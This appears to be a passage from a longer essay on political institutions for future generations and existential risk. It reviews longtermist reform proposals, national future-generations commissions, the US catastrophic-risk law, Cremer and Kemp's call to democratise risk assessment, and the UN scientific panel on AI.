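The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill wanted to leave elected governments in charge and add bodies that look after people not yet born, whereas Bostrom's proposals would have given more power to the police, a world authority or the shareholders of an AI company. As longtermists, John and MacAskill think that improving the distant future matters enormously because most of the people we could affect will live then. Their essay *Longtermist Institutional Reform* argues that it matters a great deal how far ahead governments look, because together they spend over $25 trillion a year and are the best available means of solving large coordination problems. It appeared in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection on policy and philanthropy.

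### Why governments look only a few years ahead

John and MacAskill sort the causes of political short-termism into what politicians know, what they want and what their position allows. Politicians know little about the distant effects of a policy, so they sensibly give those effects less weight. They also rely too much on recent experience. For example, officials facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS, when they could have used its own death rate and speed of spread.

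Politicians, like everyone else, tend to be impatient and to favour people they know, and their position makes this worse. They face an election every two to five years, official cost estimates rarely look more than a decade ahead, and the companies they depend on want quick results. A government also cannot bind its successors, so voters who would pay a tax now for a benefit in 30 years have good reason to doubt that later ministers will deliver it.

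This diagnosis leaves more room for reform than Persson and Savulescu's doubts about voters' psychology do, because legislators can change budget rules much more easily than human nature. John and MacAskill expect better information, protected time for long-term questions and some officials who never face re-election to correct much of the problem. Voters would still elect the government, which could reject the advice under three of the four proposals.

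But short-sighted politicians would have to create these bodies, which is the same bootstrapping problem that moral enhancement faced. John and MacAskill would therefore begin with modest reforms and hope that these build support for stronger ones. The first step is plausible, since a minister can take credit for a new commissioner immediately while spending little, but a later minister can just as easily abolish the post to save money and remove a critic.

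### Four designs

The simplest proposal is to set up research institutes inside government to publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations might choose the researchers, who would set their own agenda. The institutes couldn't block anything, though parliament might have to read their reports and reply. The researchers wouldn't earn more for being right about the distant future. John and MacAskill rely instead on the researchers' independence from politicians to keep them honest.

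The main precedent for these bodies is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 study, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful, though they were judging whether the reports helped them at the time, not whether the forecasts came true. One analysis credited the office's work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Congress still closed the office after an election gave control to a party that wanted to cut spending.

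John and MacAskill also propose posterity impact assessments, modelled on the environmental assessments developers already write. Whoever proposed a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to estimate those effects, so the assessments need no new members. John and MacAskill want a zero rate of pure time preference, so that a harm doesn't count for less merely because it happens later. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, by contrast, harm to a million people in 200 years would count the same as harm to about 19,000 people today.

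A legislator whose bill would harm later generations might face only embarrassment or, under a stricter rule, have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The stricter rule is attractive because the legislator pays when making the decision, but it wouldn't work for extinction, which is uninsurable. Governments would also be assessing their own bills, so either rule would depend heavily on opposition parties finding the mistakes. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have required British public bodies to assess effects on people living at least 25 years ahead, but it never became law.

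The third proposal is a futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve full time for about two years and could call their own expert witnesses. They would earn roughly a legislator's salary, regardless of the quality of their advice. No government has created such an assembly, but Ireland set up a temporary citizens' assembly in 2016. Its advice led to a 2018 referendum in which about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion.

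The Irish case shows that politicians sometimes act on such advice, but most of the people affected by the ban were alive and could vote. There is a little evidence that people asked to speak for later generations do so. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between more money for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. When nobody represented the later groups, 28 per cent chose the generous option, compared with 60 per cent when one member was asked to represent them. The sums were small and the future in question was near, so the result is weak support for an assembly that would have to consider the year 2300.

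#### A chamber for the future

John and MacAskill's most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Most members would be ordinary voters chosen by lot, and some might be experts chosen by lot from different fields. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people. The upper house and an independent research institute would together set measurable long-term targets, and its members would have to use these targets to justify their decisions.

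This is the only one of the four designs that pays people for being right about the future. Members' pensions would depend on how well the targets had been met several decades after they served, or on how the upper house of that day judged their work. In the second version, the members judging would know that a later house would judge them in turn. John and MacAskill hope this would lead the members of every house to look beyond their own lifetimes. They would also set an age limit so that members would probably live to collect the money.

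The scheme might work quite well for slow, measurable problems such as groundwater or public debt, but it is poorly suited to rare disasters. Suppose the members of one house halve the annual risk of a global catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding one for the next 30 years rises from about 94 to 97 per cent, so whoever sets the members' pensions will probably see no catastrophe whether or not they did their job. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to cut the pensions. The judges could instead look at near misses and the members' reasoning, but the reward would then depend on opinion again.

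John and MacAskill describe the chamber as speculative and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern nation has. They present it mainly to encourage more ambitious research on institutions.

### Ord's officials and institutions

Toby Ord is more directly concerned with extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), he wanted every major power to appoint a senior official responsible for existential risks that might arise within 20 years. He also wanted researchers to study how national and international democratic institutions could represent future generations, and whether recklessly endangering humanity could become an international crime. *Future proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) applied the first idea to Britain, proposing a chief risk officer to check how departments handled extreme risks and an independent institute to check the whole system.

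An official of this kind is much easier to create than a new chamber and can be useful within a few years. However, the official would still work for a government that might prefer to hear about short-term risks. Ord's proposal also doesn't give future people a representative, because a minister who wanted to protect only living voters could make the same appointment.

Ord's contribution to the UN Development Programme's *Uncertain Times, Unsettled Lives* (2022) describes what an institution should achieve but not how it would work. The full text is in the blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*. He compares humanity's present efforts to putting out fires, and says humanity also needs the equivalent of fire brigades and safety codes. His aim is "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

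He wants a permanent institution because humanity's long-term survival depends on keeping the risk low for many centuries. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, humanity would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting 30 centuries. For an even chance of lasting another 3,000 centuries, roughly as long as humanity has existed so far, the average risk would have to fall to about 1 in 4,300 per century.

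Ord thinks an institution for existential security would need expert forecasters, trust from the public and elites in many countries, the ability to divide burdens between those countries, and lasting political support. He suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports openly on the state of the science with input from all nations. He acknowledges that governments would have to give up some sovereignty and don't yet want to. He thinks a new crisis might make such an institution acceptable, much as the UN grew out of the Second World War.

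Ord doesn't say who would run his proposed institution, how countries would vote or what it could compel, so neither the liberal nor the democratic test can be properly applied. The bloggers who reprinted his text objected that trust has to come from communities and social movements, not political elites. They have a point about legitimacy, but communities can't divide the costs of a treaty between countries. The UN's members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, but it creates no institution with the powers Ord had in mind.

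### Four bodies that have existed

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, to run it. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills that would affect future generations. He couldn't reject a bill, but he could delay one by asking for time to prepare his opinion. Shoham's office commented on many bills, though it is hard to trace a particular law to its advice. Some legislators reportedly resented its cost and its interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law.

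Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases, comment on bills and ask authorities to stop environmental damage. He opposed a straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. The station wasn't built, though local winemakers and others had opposed it too.

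Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which took effect in 2012. The constitution replaced the country's separate ombudsmen with a single commissioner for fundamental rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of the commissioner's deputies and lost much of the office's independent power.

Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, and the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, took office the following year. The Welsh government appoints the commissioner for seven years. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations, which those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. Howe publicly opposed a new motorway around Newport and accused the government of misreading the Act to justify it. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford,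 cancelled the road because of its cost and environmental impact, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Howe probably strengthened the case against the road, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop it. Derek Walker has been commissioner since 2023.

Finland's Committee for the Future began as a temporary parliamentary committee in 1993, became permanent in 2000, and has survived many changes of government. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. The government presents a report on the future in each parliamentary term, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technology. For a study first published in 2013, it had experts assess 100 emerging technologies and their possible effects on society. The committee seldom handles legislation and can't stop it.

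None of the four made human extinction a main part of its work. The Israeli, Hungarian and Welsh offices dealt mostly with matters such as pollution, health and transport. The Finnish committee came closest because it studied powerful technologies, but it focused largely on their effects on Finland's economy and society. These bodies are therefore better evidence about whether such institutions can survive than about whether they reduce existential risk.

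John and MacAskill conclude from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. The evidence doesn't fully support this. Neither office could veto a law, and the Hungarian government reorganised the other specialist ombudsmen at the same time, so it may not have objected to future generations in particular. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which only gave advice. The Finnish committee may have lasted because its members belong to the parliament that pays for it and would themselves lose something if it closed.

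### A catastrophe law in the United States

The United States went further than these four in one respect, by passing a law specifically about catastrophic and existential risk. President Biden signed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a large defence law. The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition leaves out the other half of Bostrom's, so legislators could support the law without taking a view on whether humanity should become posthuman.

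The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes an earlier version, which would have given the work to a committee from several agencies. In the final law, Congress gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must consult outside experts and 16 sets of officials, including the president's national security adviser and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The public has no set role in the process.

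The law requires the secretary to send Congress an assessment every ten years of the risks over the next 30 years. The secretary must also add a plan for feeding, sheltering and protecting Americans after a catastrophe to the government's existing emergency plans, and FEMA must test it in an exercise. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so nobody can use the law to inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment.

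The first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), was due in December 2023 and came out about ten months late. In it, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. For AI, they thought the evidence was too poor to say with any confidence how much the risk would change.

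Congress had asked for estimates of the total risk, but Willis and colleagues give no combined figure in their summary. This is understandable, because any total would depend almost entirely on which estimate for nuclear war they chose. The estimates they report for nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent, while they put the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years.

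Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, welcomed the assessment and emphasised its judgement that climate change is not an existential risk. He worried that concern about the climate could distract people from dangers they were ignoring, as he thought it had before COVID-19. An official assessment can usefully draw attention to neglected dangers without having any power. But RAND's researchers noted that their conclusions weren't necessarily government policy, and the law doesn't require Congress to respond to them.

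The law is still in force in October 2026, but its effects have been small. The next assessment isn't due until December 2033, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too slow for AI. Congress set no deadline for the emergency plan, and the exercise is due only within a year of the plan's completion, so an administration can postpone both indefinitely by not finishing the plan. There appears to be no public record of the plan or the exercise.

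FEMA's future is also uncertain. According to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), a council appointed by President Trump wants to give states more responsibility for disasters and raise the amount of damage required to qualify for federal help. The 2022 law, by contrast, requires planners to assume that a catastrophe has largely disabled state governments. The two ideas are compatible if states handle floods and Washington prepares for catastrophes, but a smaller FEMA may have few people left to do that work.

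### Can anyone speak for people who don't exist?

Critics of these bodies object that future people can't authorise anyone to represent them. People born in 2200 can't choose or remove today's commissioners, or correct one who has misunderstood what they want.

One reply is that courts already appoint guardians to speak for infants, who can't choose or dismiss them. The comparison works for basic needs, because we can be fairly sure that people in 2200 will want enough food and protection from plagues. It works badly when people disagree about what a good future would be, and a guardian can't ask future people which they would prefer. A transhumanist guardian might oppose a permanent ban on human enhancement because it would deprive future people of a much better life, while a critic of transhumanism might support the ban to protect them.

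A better reply is that such a body's authority comes from living voters. Many people already care about later generations but find it difficult to act on this at every election, so they can elect a parliament that appoints a commissioner to remind it of those generations. The commissioner then represents a concern of present voters, who can change the law if that concern fades. Defending the commissioner this way means giving up the claim that future people are themselves represented. It also justifies an adviser more clearly than a chamber that voters can't remove.

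The idea of representing future people becomes even stranger when the risk is extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policy decisions affect who will be born, because they change when people meet and have children. If humanity dies out, a guardian who spoke only for people who will actually exist would have nobody to represent. Longtermists can answer that the loss of all those possible lives would still be terrible, but this is a disputed moral view, not a complaint that any future person could make.

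But living people would also die, so they have every reason to object. Better information and international agreements to share the cost would help them protect themselves, whether or not future people have a representative. Research institutes and Ord's risk officials therefore seem better suited to existential risk than a chamber for posterity, which would be more useful for dealing with debts and pollution that living people can leave to future generations.

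### Advice or a veto

The other main objection is that such a body would be undemocratic if it had a veto and ignored if it didn't. John and MacAskill's upper house could block laws an elected majority wanted, and voters couldn't remove its members. John and MacAskill could reply that every voter would have an equal chance of a seat and that neither house could legislate alone. Many democracies also let unelected judges strike down laws. These are reasonable answers, but courts usually enforce a written constitution, while the members of this chamber would pursue targets they had helped to set.

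A veto can stop a dangerous law, but it is also of limited use against existential risk because a company or laboratory may not need a new law to do something dangerous. If the elected house refused to regulate an engineered virus, the upper house could propose a bill but couldn't pass it alone. Giving each house the power to stop the other mainly protects existing law, which may be inadequate.

Governments can ignore advisers, though they don't always. A Welsh public body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, which makes it harder to stay silent until the subject goes away. Israel's commissioner could delay the government. Neither power overrides the voters, but both give ministers a practical reason to listen.

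The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has suggested a stronger power that still leaves the final decision to the public. If one-third of a parliament's members thought a law would seriously harm future generations, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum. His rule would easily pass the democratic test, and nobody would have to claim a mandate from the unborn. But an opposition party could use it to obstruct ordinary laws, and a government might have to wait years to pass an urgent one.

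## Cremer and Kemp's plan to democratise risk assessment

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp want ordinary people involved while experts are still working out which dangers matter and what governments should do about them. This is much earlier than under Ekeli's plan, which would let voters decide on a dangerous law once enough legislators had objected to it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that a small group with unusual values had defined existential risk for everyone else, and that the group's remedies could themselves cause a catastrophe. They were criticising their own field, since Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They published a revised version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), in an anthology.

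### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think an outlook they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count creating an extra happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

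Together these beliefs can make the present seem to matter very little. One fairly low estimate is that 10^16 people could still be born if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average (10^16 × 10^-6), more than the number of people alive today. By this arithmetic alone, a government could justify sacrificing a billion living people for that reduction. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach could recommend such a trade, and that a group of ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse it.

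They also object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because it covers a permanent halt to technology as well as extinction. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds more neutral, but someone still has to define that potential. Ord would leave this to a "long reflection" once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know whether their potential is safe until they have decided what it is. The disagreement matters most for measures that would slow technology, which a transhumanist may see as a danger and others as protection.

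### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey of philosophers in which only 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Their evidence on transhumanism comes from a 2007 survey by the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Of its 760 respondents, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

The members who replied to the survey were a narrow group. The survey can't show how rare their beliefs were, because the association asked only its own members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would agree. Members of political parties are often older and richer than their voters, and transhumanists may differ from their sympathisers in similar ways. The sample may not even represent the membership well. More than 1,100 members had answered the surveys of 2004 and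 2005, according to *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007). The survey also doesn't cover researchers on existential risk, many of whom never joined the association.

Two other results from 2007 are more relevant to who should judge risks. Reynolds (2008), a critic, noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of the survey's respondents expected new technology to cause abrupt, cataclysmic social change worldwide by 2040. Only 46 per cent believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds inferred that most expected serious conflict, though some may have been unsure. Still, people who expect a cataclysm and want to press on have an unusual attitude to risk, which supports Cremer and Kemp's argument better than the number of men does.

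The best evidence on the public's views comes from an experiment that Stefan Schubert and colleagues published in 2019. They asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Many existential risk researchers think the difference between the two catastrophes is far greater than the difference between peace and the first, because extinction also destroys the future. Fewer than a quarter of respondents agreed when they had no further information, but about three-quarters agreed when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, much better than the present. Whoever briefs a citizens' assembly could therefore greatly influence its answer.

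### When the response is the danger

Climate scientists use the term "response risk" for the harm that people may do while trying to prevent harm. Cremer and Kemp, like Dvorsky, fear that existential risk will become an excuse for emergency powers.

Cremer and Kemp's best historical example is nuclear war. Because Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, the United States kept the authority to order a nuclear attack with the president alone, although the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The government also built up unprecedented secrecy around its weapons. Cremer and Kemp conclude that these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They are right about democracy, but the effect on safety is harder to judge. President Truman had taken control of the bomb partly to keep it away from his generals, so giving the president sole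 authority reduced the danger of generals using it but created the danger of leaving the decision to one person.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is suggestive, but governments with poor hospitals and weak local services may both lose more lives and rely more on emergency powers.

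Cremer and Kemp's main warning about the future concerns Bostrom's surveillance scheme. They call it his preferred solution, but this overstates his position, because he declined to give an overall judgement. Still, the summary of policy implications printed with his 2019 paper said that handling black balls would require real-time worldwide surveillance. A busy minister is more likely to read that summary than the qualifications, and an aspiring autocrat would have no reason to mention the qualifications.

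Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who blame new technology for most of the danger so rarely propose stopping it. Bostrom and Ord prefer to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict the right order decades ahead, or that this would be easier than a ban. They point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. Governments agreed in 1976 to prohibit hostile changes to the environment, and military research on the weather seems to have declined. The ban is a real example of restraint, but a fairly easy one, because weather weapons had never worked well, and governments and companies would lose far more by giving up advanced AI.

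### What they would change

Cremer and Kemp would first separate the study of extinction from arguments about the ideal future. A virus's ability to kill everyone depends on biology, hospitals and food supplies, but it is a moral question whether it would be a tragedy if humans never became posthuman. Researchers who discuss that moral question should state their values openly.

Cremer and Kemp also want better methods. Researchers usually start with a list of hazards and ask which could kill everybody. Specialists in natural disasters also ask who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and what the response might do. For example, a medium-sized volcanic eruption that cut off important shipping routes and communication cables could do more damage than a much larger one in an empty region. Cremer and Kemp would therefore ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, including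 through wars and failed harvests, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk, which Pielke thought the American assessment had usefully answered. Their question is better but much harder to answer, and a minister with a limited budget would still need to know which dangers to tackle first.

Most of the proposals on funding come from Cremer's post about the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). She addressed them to effective altruism, the movement whose donors support much of the field. She wanted it to:

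- break up its largest funding bodies and depend less on technology billionaires
- give more people control over how money is distributed
- make funding decisions transparent
- pay for critical research and protect whistle-blowers

Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending donors. Several grantmakers, including some at Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and MacAskill offered to help critics find money. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but a researcher whose application fails often can't tell why, so the fear could persist even if it is unfounded. Cremer later said she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions, according to *How democratic is effective altruism really*.

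Cremer and Kemp's most important proposal is that policy recommendations should pass through deliberative assemblies and "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens". They give little detail about who would convene the assemblies or whether governments would have to obey them. Approval might be required before a government adopts a policy, which would give citizens a veto like that of John and MacAskill's chamber chosen by lot. It might instead be required before researchers publish a recommendation, but that would restrict free inquiry and fail the liberal test. Cremer and Kemp probably mean the first, since they had just fought to publish a paper that other people wanted to stop.

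Deciding who should take part is also difficult, because existential risks threaten people in every country. In 2021, a global citizens' assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lot, which shows that such an assembly is possible. But nobody outside the assembly could remove its members, and governments could easily ignore advice they disliked.

### Artificial canaries

Cremer worked out a more exact procedure with Jess Whittlestone, a colleague of Kemp's at Cambridge. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds collapsed before poisonous gas reached a level that would kill a person. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, wanted similar early warnings for AI, so that the public could discuss an advance before it was too late to influence it. Once someone has named the event they are worried about, the experts take three steps:

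1. They list the milestones that AI developers would have to reach first.
2. They draw an arrow from each milestone to every other one it would help to bring about.
3. They choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any that form the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with AI that manipulates voters. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns, since they know what limits their work. The campaigners might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a machine. Next, the organisers would bring together AI researchers, linguists and evolutionary biologists to list the language skills a more convincing program would need. Suppose they decide that recognising a voter's mood would help a program to keep the conversation going, choose an argument and notice suspicion. That milestone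 would have three outgoing arrows, and it would be the canary if no other milestone had more than one.

A regulator could then monitor research on recognising moods, while a citizens' jury considered which uses to allow. Cremer and Whittlestone especially want to consult the people an application is likely to affect. Experts choose the canaries, so the public has a smaller role at the beginning. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that later versions might also let citizens choose which events to worry about.

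They also tried the method on AI that could match an average adult at economically useful work. They drew a map themselves, using interviews with 25 experts, but called it far from definitive. They chose three canaries: a flexible memory, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, and abstract representations that a system can recombine. They thought these representations might underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning.

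Later events show how difficult the method is. By the end of 2022, less than two years after the paper appeared, ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation with almost anyone. Many language skills had improved together as companies trained larger models, which left little time for public debate between milestones. AI systems have since become very good at grammar and mathematics, but researchers still disagree about whether these systems contain the abstract representations that were supposed to develop before those skills. A regulator waiting for agreement on that canary might have missed the advance it was meant to predict.

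Cremer and Whittlestone had foreseen some of this. They warned that one breakthrough might quickly lead to others, and they preferred false alarms to missed warnings. They also recognised that a good map of the route to powerful AI might help developers get there faster. The maps may work better for a narrow application, where experts know the obstacles, than for human-level AI.

### Can citizens judge technical risks?

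Cremer and Kemp expect a varied group to make better judgements than a few similar experts, partly because its members' mistakes may cancel out. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10 per cent. Three experts estimate 14, 15 and 16 per cent, so their average is 15. Three citizens estimate 1, 3 and 25 per cent. Each citizen is further from the truth than any expert, but the citizens' average is about 9.7. Mistakes cancel out only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If all three citizens had seen the same frightening film and answered 30, 40 and 50 per cent, their average would be 40.

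Cremer and Kemp also rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and gives no real support to claims about human groups. Trials with citizens are therefore better evidence.

In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and researchers in Manchester helped run two citizens' juries on AI, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared accurate systems that couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for screening job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders. The jurors drew sensible distinctions, and the regulator used the findings in its guidance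 on explaining AI decisions.

The British government had organised a much larger debate on genetically modified crops in 2003. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, and most of the roughly 37,000 forms were hostile to the crops. People who already opposed the crops had more reason to take part, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who hadn't been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, then met again after two weeks of learning about the subject. They became more willing to accept some possible benefits, such as new medicines, but also more worried about the risks. A scientist who thinks the crops are safe might conclude that deliberation had failed, but an opponent of the crops might disagree.

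Both trials show that people without technical training can understand a difficult subject well enough to say what they want from it, but not that they can estimate the chance of a rare disaster, which nobody asked them to do. Cremer and Whittlestone mention successful consultations in Taiwan and a review of 38 cases around the world, but accept that success is hard to compare because organisers have different goals. A fact forum could make the technical part easier for a jury by listing what the experts agree on. The jury could then decide how much risk people should accept, and whether developers must prove that a technology is safe.

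Cremer and Kemp also hope that citizens would prevent extreme measures. They cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons, and argue that voters won't tolerate a catastrophe that could kill many of them. But the victims may live in other countries. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war in which the United States could avoid losing 20,000 soldiers by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent of the Americans surveyed approved of the bombing. Deliberation might have changed some minds, but the result is another reason to include people from the countries that would suffer from a decision.

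### Kemp's argument from history

Kemp made a broader case for popular control in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. He gave a talk on the book to first-year students in April 2026, which Stanford University reported in *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026). His "Goliaths" are hierarchies in which the rich turn their wealth into political power and take more and more from everyone else, until the weakened society falls apart. He thinks more equal societies are better at surviving crises. He wants citizen juries, briefed by experts, to have a say in decisions that private companies now make about technologies such as AI. According to El Podcast's introduction to an interview with him about the book, his reforms also include curbing the power of the rich and regulating nuclear weapons.

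The historical argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Great inequality was common in the empires that collapsed, but also in empires that lasted for centuries, so inequality alone can't explain why some collapsed and others lasted. Lotteries can also spread power without making the people who hold it cautious. Kemp praises ancient Athens for sharing out public duties by lottery, which made it harder for an elite to keep control. Yet in 415 BC Athenian citizens, a group that excluded women and slaves, voted to send a huge expedition to Sicily and lost nearly all of it.

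Kemp has a better argument that doesn't depend on ancient history. He and Cremer point out that the main creators of dangerous technology are armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states. They receive much of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. A jury drawn from the general public would have less reason to accept that risk, even if its members knew no more about the technology than a company's directors did.

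### Replies from the field

Some of the paper's reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least didn't dominate the field. Work on extinction needn't depend on transhumanist values. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion to reduce the chance of human extinction in the next decade by one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, this would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, made a similar argument in 2023 and recommended it because ordinary voters could accept it.

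Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give people reason to prevent extinction. They object to what the techno-utopian approach adds, especially the priority it gives to the distant future and its fear of slower progress. But their critics have a point. Cremer and Kemp wrote that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a long future without industry. A commenter on Cremer's post replied that nearly half of all children could die young in such a world, and people can want modern medicine without wanting to become posthuman. Ord had also warned in *The Precipice* against fanaticism and taking drastic action alone, so it is unfair to assume that everyone who cares about the distant future would accept sacrificing a billion people.

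Another objection is that the public lacks the time or knowledge to take part. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that public attention is limited, which is one reason they want canaries. Porter and Gibbons's point that voters have little reason to study policy applies less to jurors, who are paid to study one question and have a real influence on the answer. Juries needn't cost much. If an 18-member jury spent five days on each of the 107 ideas that the Global Priorities Project collected for its 2017 report, the jurors would work 9,630 days in all, and at £100 a day their fees would be less than £1 million. It would be harder to find balanced experts to brief the jurors, and to finish before the technology had changed, than to pay for the juries.

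The most difficult objection concerns dangerous information. Cremer wanted effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", meaning information that could help someone do harm. Some commenters on her post disliked any attempt to suppress ideas, but one asked whether this change should extend to the most promising ways to make a biological weapon that could kill everyone, which would be far more dangerous than anything in Cremer and Kemp's paper.

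A jury often wouldn't need the dangerous technical details. For example, it could decide whether laboratories should be allowed to make viruses more contagious without learning how to do it. When the details do matter, jurors could hear them in private under a duty of secrecy, as some courts already hear evidence about national security. But everyone else would then have to trust the jurors and the officials who chose what to show them, and each additional juror would increase the risk of a leak.

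## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary citizens to help judge dangerous technologies, but the United Nations has given the job of judging AI to experts. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI study subjects ranging from crop forecasts to chatbots for children, so existential risk is only a small part of their work. Transhumanists did not create the panel, but it resembles several bodies they proposed, because its scientists and other experts advise governments about a technology that some members think could be catastrophic. The best-known member who holds this view is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the panel's two chairs.

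### How governments set it up

An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and governments agreed to the idea that September. They spent almost another year negotiating the details. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in August, calls for one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel may add shorter "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are necessary. Its members review existing research instead of doing their own, and they may not study military uses of AI. Their reports should help governments choose policies without telling them which to choose.

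The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then invited applications. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Guterres had to consider expertise, the mix of disciplines, and the balance of regions and sexes. He also had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. His list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Most were computer scientists, but the list also included an economist, a philosopher and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who became the other chair.

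In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate argued that the panel far exceeded the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. This is a weak objection to the panel, which can't dictate anything. But the vote matters because American companies build many of the most capable AI systems, and their government had rejected the panel before it met. The members' three-year terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

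Governments kept assessment separate from politics by creating a second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies and campaigners meet there for up to two days a year, and the panel presents its report at the meeting. Unlike the agencies that Hughes proposed, neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory or punish a country, so regulation stays with national governments.

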